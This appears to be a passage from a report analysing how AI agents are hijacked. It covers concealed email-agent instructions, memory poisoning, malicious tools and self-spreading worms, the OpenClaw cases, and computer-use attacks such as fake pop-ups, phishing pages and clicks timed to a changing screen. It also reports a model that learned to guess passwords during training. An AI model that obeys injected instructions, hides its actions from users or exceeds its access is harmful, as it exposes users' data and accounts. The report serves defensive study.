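Concealment matters because the user will probably read only the agent's final report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes it part of the attacker's goal in most of its tests. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the summary looks complete and the user misses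 the deadline. No data leave the mailbox, so a filter on outgoing mail would not help. The agent's log shows what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC calls language models confused deputies, a term that comes from an incident that didn't involve AI. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, and had permission to write them to a company directory that also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer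 did not.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. He found nothing wrong with the compiler's code for writing debugging output.

Similarly, the mail agent gets its authority from the employee but some of its instructions from a stranger, and the mail server checks only the authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every tool call raises the questions of who gave the agent authority for it and where the text that prompted it came from. Both questions apply to an inbox, because the agent has permission to use it and it is also a source of untrusted text.

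*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition of *confused deputy*, in which the agent accesses a resource that it is permitted to access but its user is not. For example, an employee without access to salary data might get it by asking an agent that has access. The invoice attack does not qualify under this definition because the agent's user is allowed to read the bank correspondence. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal.

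The narrow definition fits Hardy's customer, who was a legitimate user of the compiler. The broad definition seems more useful for agents because it keeps the essential feature that the person who chose the target had no right to it. The two kinds of case also need different checks, since comparing the user's permissions with the agent's would stop the salary request but not the invoice attack.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer could not have supplied a capability for the billing file. This works for a compiler because its code determines which capability it uses for each operation. In the mail agent, the model, which the stranger has misled, makes that choice.

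### How often hijacking succeeds

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. The tests in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. They used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments with tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task came across text containing instructions to do something else.

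The strongest known attack hijacked the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time, in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some office tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular deployment.

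CAISI also repeated attacks with five malicious goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to holding the user's files to ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time in some cases, so the average is a poor guide to the success rate for any particular goal.

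Dziemian and colleagues analysed a much larger competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for agents that call tools was 4.82%.

These figures are not comparable with CAISI's 81%. The competition counted every failed experiment, including those by beginners, while CAISI reported the best attack of a team of specialists. Most of the competition's scenarios also required concealment. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while the sender of the invoice message would have neither advantage. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a low rate per attempt doesn't mean that most tasks are safe.

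Dziemian and colleagues then tried some of the successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the others 44 to 81% of the time. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights, had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak public model may therefore learn little about how to attack a strong closed one.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 public attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events or documents, hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other models with public weights, but not as long as the closed American ones. This search covered only one malicious task and one entry route.

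Anthropic's models have the lowest recent attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. If the Opus 5 rate held outside the test, an attacker who could make 15 attempts on each of 1,000 Opus 5 agents would hijack about 20.

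Comparisons between developers are less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, in which an automated attacker inserts text into recorded sessions and the model being tested continues from there. The attacker had been trained against Claude models, so another company's model might do well partly because the attacker had less training against it. A model may also behave oddly when it continues a session that a different model began.

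### Poisoned memory

Those tests all end with the session, but an agent with memory can act on an instruction in a later session. A typical memory system stores notes on what happened in each session. Before the next session, it looks for notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference could leak every later one.

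Yang and colleagues measured this effect as follows:

1. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences, each within one environment, with one session per task.
2. They added a malicious text to a single tool result in the first session.
3. They let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The model started every session afresh, so the text could influence it only through memory.
4. They repeated the test with texts that another model had improved by trial and error, using a description of the memory system.

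They ran this with five memory systems, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Runs that stored some of the text | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same with improved texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
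| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

The differences depend partly on what each system stores and returns. Mem0 extracts individual facts from a session and may lose the instruction in the process. Graphiti stores more of the session but returns only short statements about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full malicious text was in memory but missing from what Graphiti returned.

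An agent can also ignore an instruction at first and obey it later. With improved texts and A-MEM, the agent obeyed during the first session in 19% of runs, but in at least one later session in 71%. So in at least half of the runs, the agent stored the instruction without following it in the first session, then obeyed it later. A test that ended after one session would have counted these attacks as failures.

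Text may gain authority when an agent stores it in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) examines Hermes, an agent whose software copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. Text from a stranger's email can therefore end up in the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions. The paper also found that agents that store and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison, although this freedom makes them better at long tasks.

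The rates in the table come from agents that started with an empty memory. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations beforehand and mixed tasks from all four environments, even the improved texts affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But 45% of the runs with Memora included at least one successful attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study of attacks through ordinary queries, which reported success rates above 70% on most datasets, largely in idealised settings.

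Poisoned memory resembles stored cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website saves a comment containing hidden code and other visitors' browsers later run it. The website's developer can prevent this by making browsers treat comments as plain text. The developer of a memory system can't do the same, because the model has to read its notes as language to use them. The model may also have reworded the malicious instruction when saving it, so that a search for the original text finds nothing.

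### Tools, add-ons and credentials

One way to separate new kinds of attack from ordinary software attacks against agents is to ask whether the attack would still work if a conventional program with the same permissions replaced the model. If so, it is an ordinary software attack.

**Misleading tool descriptions** fail this test, so they are new. A model chooses among its tools using descriptions written by the tools' suppliers. A dishonest supplier could describe a calendar tool in a way that makes the model include private messages in its requests. An ordinary program calls the functions its programmer chose, regardless of how they are described. The model's input includes the description from the start, so it can influence an agent that never uses the tool.

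**Tools altered after approval** are a partly new threat. A company might check a tool in March and miss a change that the supplier makes in April. Software updates have always carried this risk, and defenders can respond by pinning the version they use. But with an agent, the supplier only has to change the tool's description, which a scan of the tool's code would not detect. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the company may not have any code to scan. Attackers can also change content that an agent fetches repeatedly. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a compromised agent keeps reading from a source that the attacker controls, so the attacker can send it new instructions without compromising it again.

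**Malicious add-ons** that contain harmful code are a familiar threat, since criminals have long hidden such code in packages that programmers download. An add-on for an agent can also consist of written instructions, which work only because a model follows them. Checking add-ons by hand is hardly practical at the current scale. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one protocol alone.

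**Stolen credentials** are a problem for ordinary software too. Many agents use *bearer tokens*, strings that give access to whoever presents them. *Delegation Without Trust* includes an attacker who takes such a token from an agent or tool and uses it from elsewhere. Agents also create a new way to steal tokens, because an attacker may be able to persuade an agent to reveal one it can read.

**Overbroad credentials**, which give an agent more permissions than its task requires, are a vulnerability rather than an attack. *DelegateGuard* (2026) considers them a deeper cause of many agent attacks than prompt injection. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second often gets more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. Overbroad credentials are an old problem too, but they are harder to avoid with agents because developers often can't predict which permissions a task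 will require.

### From one agent to another

A hidden instruction can reach one agent through another agent's notes, as in the two-agent version of the email assistant. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes such attacks to implicit trust, meaning that agents accept each other's instructions or summaries without checking who had the authority to give them. An agent that acts on them becomes a confused deputy.

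In *MemPoison* (2026), an experiment with ten agents, attacks through other agents and through tool results corrupted shared memory more often than attacks through user input. Developers who focus on user input would therefore protect the less vulnerable route.

An instruction that tells each agent to pass it on can spread as a worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces this idea to Morris II, which demonstrated self-copying prompts, and to Prompt Infection, which spread directly from model to model. The attack in *AgentWorm* is more persistent. It first gets the agent to save the instruction in a file that its software loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent adds the instruction to its messages in channels it shares with other agents. If another agent does not accept the instruction at once, the compromised agent can continue the conversation and try again.

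Whether a worm spreads depends on how many agents it reaches and how often they obey its instructions. Suppose a compromised mail agent writes to *k* contacts, a share *a* of them have an agent that can read and send mail, and a share *q* of those agents obey. Each compromised agent then compromises *kaq* others on average, and the worm dies out if this number is below 1. With 200 contacts, *a* = 1% and *q* = 2%, *kaq* is 0.04. If half of the contacts had such agents, with *q* unchanged, *kaq* would be 2 and the worm would spread. Teams of agents inside a company are more exposed because every recipient is an agent.

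*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that spread between different agent products without any human action. It could do so because all of the products read text and store it in files that they load later, so this kind of worm doesn't need a coding error that the products share. The older Slammer worm could infect only computers that ran a certain faulty program.

### The OpenClaw investigation

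OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts with little supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases that had come to light within ten days.

| Case | How the attack works | What the attacker gains | Ordinary or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels, January 25 | The attacker finds a panel that its owner has left open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control of the *container*, the isolated environment in which the agent runs | Mostly ordinary |
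| Poisoned add-on, January 26 | The victim installs an add-on with a malicious prompt hidden inside it | The ability to run any code on the victim's computer | An ordinary route with a new kind of content |
| Malicious link, February 1 | The victim clicks, and the web page sends the agent's software commands in the victim's name | Full control of the computer | Ordinary |
| Malicious web page, February 3 | The agent reads a page whose text imitates the markers that control the model | Lasting remote control through instructions added to later system prompts | New |

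MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may exploit more than low-level bugs. Attackers can also abuse trust, configuration and autonomy to turn ordinary features into entry points. The cases partly support this. The exposed panels and the malicious link are familiar web security failures, but they were so damaging because a single program held the credentials for many services and could run commands.

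Once the malicious link's page had access to OpenClaw's settings, it could also turn off the requirement that the user confirm actions, and then run commands outside the agent's protected environment. Confirmation prompts therefore offer less protection if the agent's own software can turn them off.

MITRE also criticised OpenClaw's memory, which stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, without recording how far to trust each or setting an expiry date. OpenClaw could also delete files and send data out without approval.

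The four cases came from security researchers rather than criminals, so they show what was possible, not how often it happened. The researchers exploited flaws in the add-on registry to make their add-on seem trustworthy, and the add-on reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. If those flaws also let them inflate the counter, far fewer people may have installed it. MITRE identified seven new techniques, which it called unique to OpenClaw. It also said that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, so the seven were probably new only to MITRE's catalogue.

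### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Many attacks on agents target the surrounding software, so the way an agent connects to its tools might affect its security. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared two architectures in 3,250 attack scenarios with seven models.

The mail agent uses its tools through *function calling*, in which the developer's program sends the model a definition of each tool and runs the functions the model requests. In the version Gasmi and colleagues tested, all tools shared the agent's security context, so an attacker who compromised one part could easily reach the others.

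The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A client in the agent's program gets a list of available tools from separate servers. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the request to the right server, which runs the tool and returns the result. This separates the agent from its tools, but also introduces more text and more suppliers. The two architectures can be used together, since an application that uses MCP often still presents the tools to its model as functions.

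Overall, 73.5% of attacks succeeded against function calling and 62.59% against MCP. This suggests that MCP is safer, but the order reverses for attacks aimed at the model:

| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for example through prompt injection | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software, for example through altered parameters or tools | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

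The overall figures are very close to the simple averages of the two rows above them, so they depend on weighting both kinds of attack about equally. If a share *w* of attacks targets the model, the expected rates are 59*w* + 88(1 − *w*) for function calling and 68.3*w* + 57(1 − *w*) for MCP. These are equal when *w* is about 0.77. If 90% of attacks target the model, function calling has the lower rate, at 62% compared with 67% for MCP.

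An attacker who can only send email to the mail agent has to attack the model, so the first row of the table is more relevant to this case than the overall figures. Many of the software attacks require the attacker to intercept or change the traffic between the agent and its tools, which would already be a serious break-in. A company more worried about intruders in its network might reasonably look at the second row.

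Gasmi and colleagues also varied the complexity of the attacks. Of the attacks, 40% were simple and used one technique, 30% combined several techniques, and 30% were *chained*, meaning they passed through successive parts of the system. Five-step chains had the highest success rates, between 91% and 96%.

This result is hard to reconcile with their definition of a chain, in which each step can begin only if the previous one has worked. A chain's success rate should then be the product of the rates of its steps, *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ. Five steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time, and adding a step could never raise the rate. But the measured rates rose with length, from 35% for one step to 95% for five in one function-calling setup, and from 51% to 91% in one MCP setup.

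One possible explanation is that a chain counted as successful if any of its steps worked. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time. At 51% each, they would do so 97% of the time. Both results are fairly close to the measured rates. In that case, the result would mostly show that five attempts succeed more often than one. The figures for simple attacks also conflict. One passage gives 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, so the passages disagree about which rate is higher.

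The models are also old, including GPT-4.1, o1 and the Claude 3.5 generation that CAISI had hijacked in January 2025. Gasmi and colleagues ran them in default configurations without extra protection. Newer models resist prompt injection much better, so testing them would probably lower the figures in the first row of the table more than those in the second, because a better model does not fix a server that accepts altered parameters. The pooled figures therefore don't show how the two architectures would rank for agents deployed today.

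## Attacks on computer-use tools

Function calling and MCP both produce requests in a fixed format, which other software can inspect before anything happens. A computer-use tool responds to pictures with mouse movements and keystrokes. It works in a loop:

1. The software takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, along with the user's task and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model interprets the picture. It has to recognise buttons and text fields, read the words, and locate the element it needs, which researchers call *grounding*.
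3. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates or some text to type.
4. The software carries out the action as if the user had done it.
5. The software takes a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, write the model's part as a policy

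π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c),

which chooses an action aₜ at step t, given the tool's internal state hₜ, the latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the constraints c. An outside attacker can't edit the goal or the constraints, but can often supply part of the observation. The observation is also incomplete, since it shows only what was visible when the software took the screenshot.

### What a screen adds

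Anything on the screen can become an input. Anthropic, which makes a browser extension of this kind, says that every web page, embedded document, advert and dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions. A single shopping page may contain text from the shop, its sellers, reviewers and advertisers. The mail agent's software can at least identify which tool returned each piece of text, whereas a screenshot merges everything into one image.

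The tool's actions also lack the limits of a function call. A 1920-by-1080-pixel screen has about 2 million positions to click, and the effect of each click depends on what is there at that moment. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that a simple action can be unsafe, because one click can confirm a destructive operation. Terminal commands are easier to log and review than clicks, but they usually give more direct control over files and networks.

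A tool that works in the user's own browser can use every account the user is logged in to there. After a login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats requests with that cookie as the user's, so the tool needs no password. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading the user's mail on another, but the tool can bypass this separation by reading in one tab and typing in another, as the user could. Webmail is especially valuable to an attacker because many sites will email a password reset link on request, which the tool can use to get into accounts where the user was not logged in.

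An agent can acquire such authority in the middle of a task. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar. When he returned a few minutes later, he saw it open a window in his regular Firefox browser and go to the relevant part of the page. He had not told it to use a browser. He would have classified this installation as a coding assistant, but for a few minutes it was also operating a browser.

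Finally, the screen can change between the model's last screenshot and its click. If the model takes four seconds to choose an action, the click is based on a screenshot that is four seconds old. People also misclick when a page shifts, but they watch the page continuously, while the tool receives a series of still images. The xterm flaw was an older example of a dangerous gap between checking something and using it.

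### How the attacks work

Attackers can use indirect prompt injection against a computer-use tool by placing instructions in the pages or images it views on screen. A filter that searches the page's code for suspicious sentences will miss words that appear only inside an image.

Some attacks on the model's perception don't need a command. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes *adversarial attacks*, which manipulate the tool's input or surroundings to cause harmful behaviour, and *reasoning gap attacks*, which send it conflicting signals. For example, if a tool reads both the screenshot and the page's code, an attacker could label the same button "Cancel" in one and "Pay" in the other.

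A deceptive pop-up covers the page, so the tool has to deal with it before continuing. The attacker exploits this by making the harmful option look like the way to proceed.

OpenAI contrasts prompt injection against its browser agent with phishing, because the attacker targets the agent instead of deceiving a person. However, attackers can also phish the agent. A fake login page contains no hidden instruction, but a tool that mistakes it for the real one will enter the username and password. The best clue is often a slightly wrong web address, which takes up a tiny part of the screenshot.

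An attack that exploits the gap between looking and clicking works differently:

1. The attacker's page shows a harmless button, such as "Close".
2. The software takes a screenshot, and the model correctly decides to click the button.
3. While the model is still working, the page puts something else at those coordinates.
4. The software clicks there.

A web page can rearrange only its own contents, but it may be able to open a window over another site and close it just before the model clicks, so that the click lands on the site underneath. Chen, Liu and colleagues list such timing failures among the weaknesses of low-level clicks and keystrokes, along with *clickjacking*, in which a decoy hides what a click will activate. Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't prevent the timing attack, because the model reads the screenshot correctly but the screen changes before it clicks.

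### The invoice message in a logged-in browser

The employee asks the browser assistant to handle the morning's mail. It opens the invoice message, and the next screenshot includes the pale text. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant clicks on the search box, types a query about bank details, opens a result, copies its text, starts a new message and enters the outside address. An attack that takes the mail agent two tool calls might take a dozen turns of the loop here. The extra steps give the assistant more chances to misclick and an employee who is watching more time to notice. But the webmail site receives only what look like ordinary clicks from a logged-in employee.

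The sender could also instruct the assistant to change a supplier's account number in the accounting software or make a payment through the bank. The bank may require a one-time code. If it sends the code by email, the assistant can read it, but a code sent to the employee's phone would stop the attack unless the employee entered it.

A link in the message makes other attacks possible:

| What the sender prepares | What the assistant does if the attack works | What went wrong |
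|---|---|---|
| Pale text in the message | Sends out the bank correspondence | The model obeyed a stranger |
| A link to an "invoice" page with a pop-up | Clicks a button that gives the sender access to stored files | The model took the pop-up for a routine request |
| A link to a copy of the webmail login page | Enters the employee's password, if it has it | The model took the page for the real one |
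| A link to a page that changes before the click | Clicks something that was not in the screenshot | The screen changed after the model had read it correctly |

Only the first attack requires an instruction for the model, so a company that tested its assistant only against prompt injection could miss the other three.

### Two ways to classify these threats

Chen, Wu and colleagues found more than 700 possibly relevant papers from 2022 onwards and selected 124 for closer analysis. Their category of "computer-using agents" is broader than tools that act only by mouse and keyboard, since these agents can also call functions and run commands. They divide such an agent into *perception* (taking in the screen and other inputs), a *brain* (reasoning, planning and remembering) and *action* (carrying out the decisions).

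Their taxonomy has eight *intrinsic* threats, which come from the agent itself, and eight *extrinsic* ones, which come from outside attackers or malicious users. It describes each by its source, the components it affects and its threat model. The possible sources are the environment, the prompt, the model and the user, and each can be primary or secondary. The extrinsic threats are:

| Extrinsic threat | Primary source | Affected components | Threat model |
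|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Environment | Perception | Malicious attacker |
| Prompt injection | Environment and prompt | Perception and brain | Malicious attacker |
| Jailbreak | Prompt | Perception and brain | Malicious attacker |
| Memory attack | Model | Brain and action | Malicious attacker |
| Backdoor | Model | Brain and action | Malicious attacker |
| Reasoning gap attack | Model | Brain | Malicious attacker |
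| System sabotage (tricking the agent into damaging its computer) | User | Action | Malicious attacker |
| Web hacking (using the agent to break into websites) | User | Action | Malicious user |

The intrinsic threats are difficulty understanding the interface, scheduling errors, misalignment, hallucination, too much context, social and cultural mistakes, slow responses, and badly formed function calls. All eight have the model as their primary source, so the primary source dimension does not distinguish them. For extrinsic threats, the threat model dimension identifies who causes the harm, but for intrinsic ones it gives a stage or aspect of building the agent, such as training or architecture.

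The extrinsic categories overlap because some describe a method and others a result. If a hidden instruction makes a tool delete important files, the attack is both prompt injection and system sabotage. These two categories also have different primary sources and affected components, so the choice of label changes the rest of the classification.

The attack that changes the screen before a click is even harder to classify. It exploits slow responses, which are listed as an intrinsic threat but would be a vulnerability under the usual security definitions. The closest extrinsic entry is the adversarial attack, but that affects perception, which worked correctly here.

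Chen, Liu and colleagues organise failures by architecture and life cycle instead. Their three layers are perception, decision and execution, much like the components in the earlier survey. The four stages are:

- *Creation*: the developer trains the model and chooses the kinds of action it can take.
- *Deployment*: someone connects it to accounts, tools and permissions.
- *Operation*: it works on live tasks.
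- *Maintenance*: the model, the websites and the tools change after release.

This gives 12 combinations of layer and stage. The main purpose is to distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where someone made it possible. A case belongs to the earliest stage at which the problem was materially introduced or could still have been constrained.

A problem reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows why this can be useful. Some of the simulated computers used in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and it began guessing them in other simulations too. Anthropic removed the faulty simulations from future training. If the browser assistant guessed a password at the small company, the failure would appear during operation, but the framework would assign it to creation,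 where it should be fixed. The scheme by Chen, Wu and colleagues would probably classify it as misalignment with the model as its source, which gives less guidance on what to fix.

The assignment rule works less well for the invoice message. The attack happens during operation, but the company could have prevented some of the damage at deployment by using a browser without access to the bank, and at creation the developer could have trained the model better. If we read "could still have been constrained" literally, most failures belong to creation. If people instead look for the main cause, as Chen, Liu and colleagues do in their examples, they may disagree about what it was. Chen, Liu and colleagues present the framework as a practical aid and acknowledge that real incidents don't fall neatly into exclusive classes.

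Neither of the framework's dimensions records whether there was an attacker. This makes the framework less useful for counting attacks, but more useful for cases where a tool does something harmful during a task that seemed harmless.

### Harm from harmless requests

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) created OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks in 12 categories. Every user instruction looks harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is already on the screen, as phishing pages, risky financial sites, illegal content or pop-ups. In the other 141, the tool causes the harm by carrying out the task, for example by forwarding a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords. These tasks also cover malware, sabotage, code injection, fraud, deceptive agreements, misinformation and harassment.

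The tools worked from screenshots on a simulated Linux desktop. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run caused a harm they had described in advance. Opening a phishing page counted only if the tool also submitted personal information. For the pop-ups, the tool only had to click the option that indicated trust.

The tests covered six models with public weights (two versions of EvoCUA, three of OpenCUA, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B), Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, and systems in which one model plans the task and another operates the screen. The table includes four of the results, with overall rates for Opus and EvoCUA calculated from their rates in the two groups.

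| System | Phishing | Pop-ups | All dangers on the screen | Harm caused by the tool | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 57.8% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 94.0% | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 planning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet operating | 98.4% | 90.0% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

Counting a task as harmful if any of its three runs causes harm raises these rates. If every task had the same independent probability *p* of harm per run, Sonnet's 73% would mean 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.73, so *p* would be about 35%. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the average rate per run could be anywhere from 35% to 73%, and even 35% would be alarming for a tool with access to a bank account.

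None of the models with public weights explicitly refused a task in all three runs. The larger ones tended to do more harm, apparently because they were better at completing the tasks. A weak tool can therefore seem safe on such a benchmark simply because it can't operate the interface well enough to complete the tasks.

When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the harmful purpose explicit, the Claude models recognised it much better and the attack success rate fell substantially. They also found that refusals came mostly in the first few steps, which is a serious weakness in a tool that may not encounter a phishing page until its tenth step. Tests with openly harmful requests therefore don't show how a tool will behave when the harm appears only partway through a task. In one such test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks.

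Splitting the work between models made the results worse. Ding and colleagues think this happened because the planner divided the task into pieces that hid its harmful purpose from the operator. The rate was still about 91% when Sonnet was both planner and operator, so GPT-5 was not the only cause. The combined system may also have completed more of the harmful tasks because it could take up to 25 steps, while Sonnet alone could take at most 15.

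OS-Blind uses "attack" loosely, since its confidential document example may not involve an attacker. Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models, so the rates do not describe its current products.

### The same model in several settings

Comparing the same model with and without a screen would show whether the screen makes it easier to hijack. Anthropic's September 2026 card comes close to this comparison, with prompt injection results for coding, computer use and browser use. All figures in this table are for models that reason before answering and lack Anthropic's additional *probes*, which look for injected instructions in tool results.

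| Test | Scenarios and attempts on each | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 × 200 | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser use | 110 × 10 | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Fable 5.1 appears far safer in computer use than in coding in one test, but less safe in another test from the same card. The second test used 1,804 fixed attacks that had worked on several models in competitions run by Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

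Differences between attackers explain part of this. In the coding tests, an automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The computer-use attacker also optimised its attacks directly against the test cases, but for the browser tests of the newer models, Anthropic reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7. Coding with Sonnet 5 looks safer than computer use when tested with the older coding attacker, but much more dangerous when the stronger one is used on the same 40 scenarios.

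The share of scenarios with a successful attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In computer use, only 2 of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so 14% of the scenarios had at least one success. In browser use, 10 of 110 scenarios (9%) did. The attacker had 20 times as many attempts at each computer-use scenario, so browser use looks safer when measured by scenario, even though a larger share of the individual attacks succeeded there.

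The results for Fable 5.1 also partly reflect other models, because an older model answers when a safety classifier flags a request as too close to hacking or dangerous biology. With the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered, but the classifier had selected those requests, so they may have contained easier attacks.

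The effect is smaller in the browser test but still large enough to distort the result. Older models took over in about 16% of the 1,100 attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts where an older model took over and 0.9% of the rest. Anthropic also ran this test inside its product Claude Cowork, without the usual safeguards. With its strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

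A fair comparison between settings would use the same model, malicious goals, attacker effort and number of attempts in each. Some differences would still be hard to remove, because an attack hidden in a code file may not have a close equivalent in a picture.

VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. That equals 11 of 14 scenarios, so the test probably used the same set on which Fable 5.1 failed in only two. If so, and if the attackers were about equally strong, Anthropic's models have become much harder to hijack through a graphical interface since February 2026.

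Even a test with the same name can change within months. In July, The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card lists 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The card lists 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, but this figure combines coding, tool use and computer use.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when the attack arrived directly in a chat and more when it came through tools and outside content. This fits the general pattern that agents are more exposed than chatbots, but the results do not separate attacks through a browser from attacks through a function call. The technology blog Tenten reports that unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test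 fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Unintended behaviour can occur without an attacker, so these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's injection rates.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 too, announcing the new version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the new version's system card also covers prompt injection, so the September figures are best read as a comparison of test designs rather than a guide to the newest model.

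## Controls and how they change with the setting

Anthropic's browser tests combine a model trained to resist injected instructions with extra safeguards around it. The small company can add its own safeguards but cannot retrain the model. Some controls make the invoice message less likely to fool the assistant, and others limit what the assistant can do if it is fooled.

### Training the model to resist

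Developers train a model on many examples of injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. They assume this training will carry over to attacks that were not in the examples. The training helps in all three settings because the summariser, the mail agent and the browser assistant all use the same model, but a model trained mostly on text may do worse with injected instructions in a screenshot.

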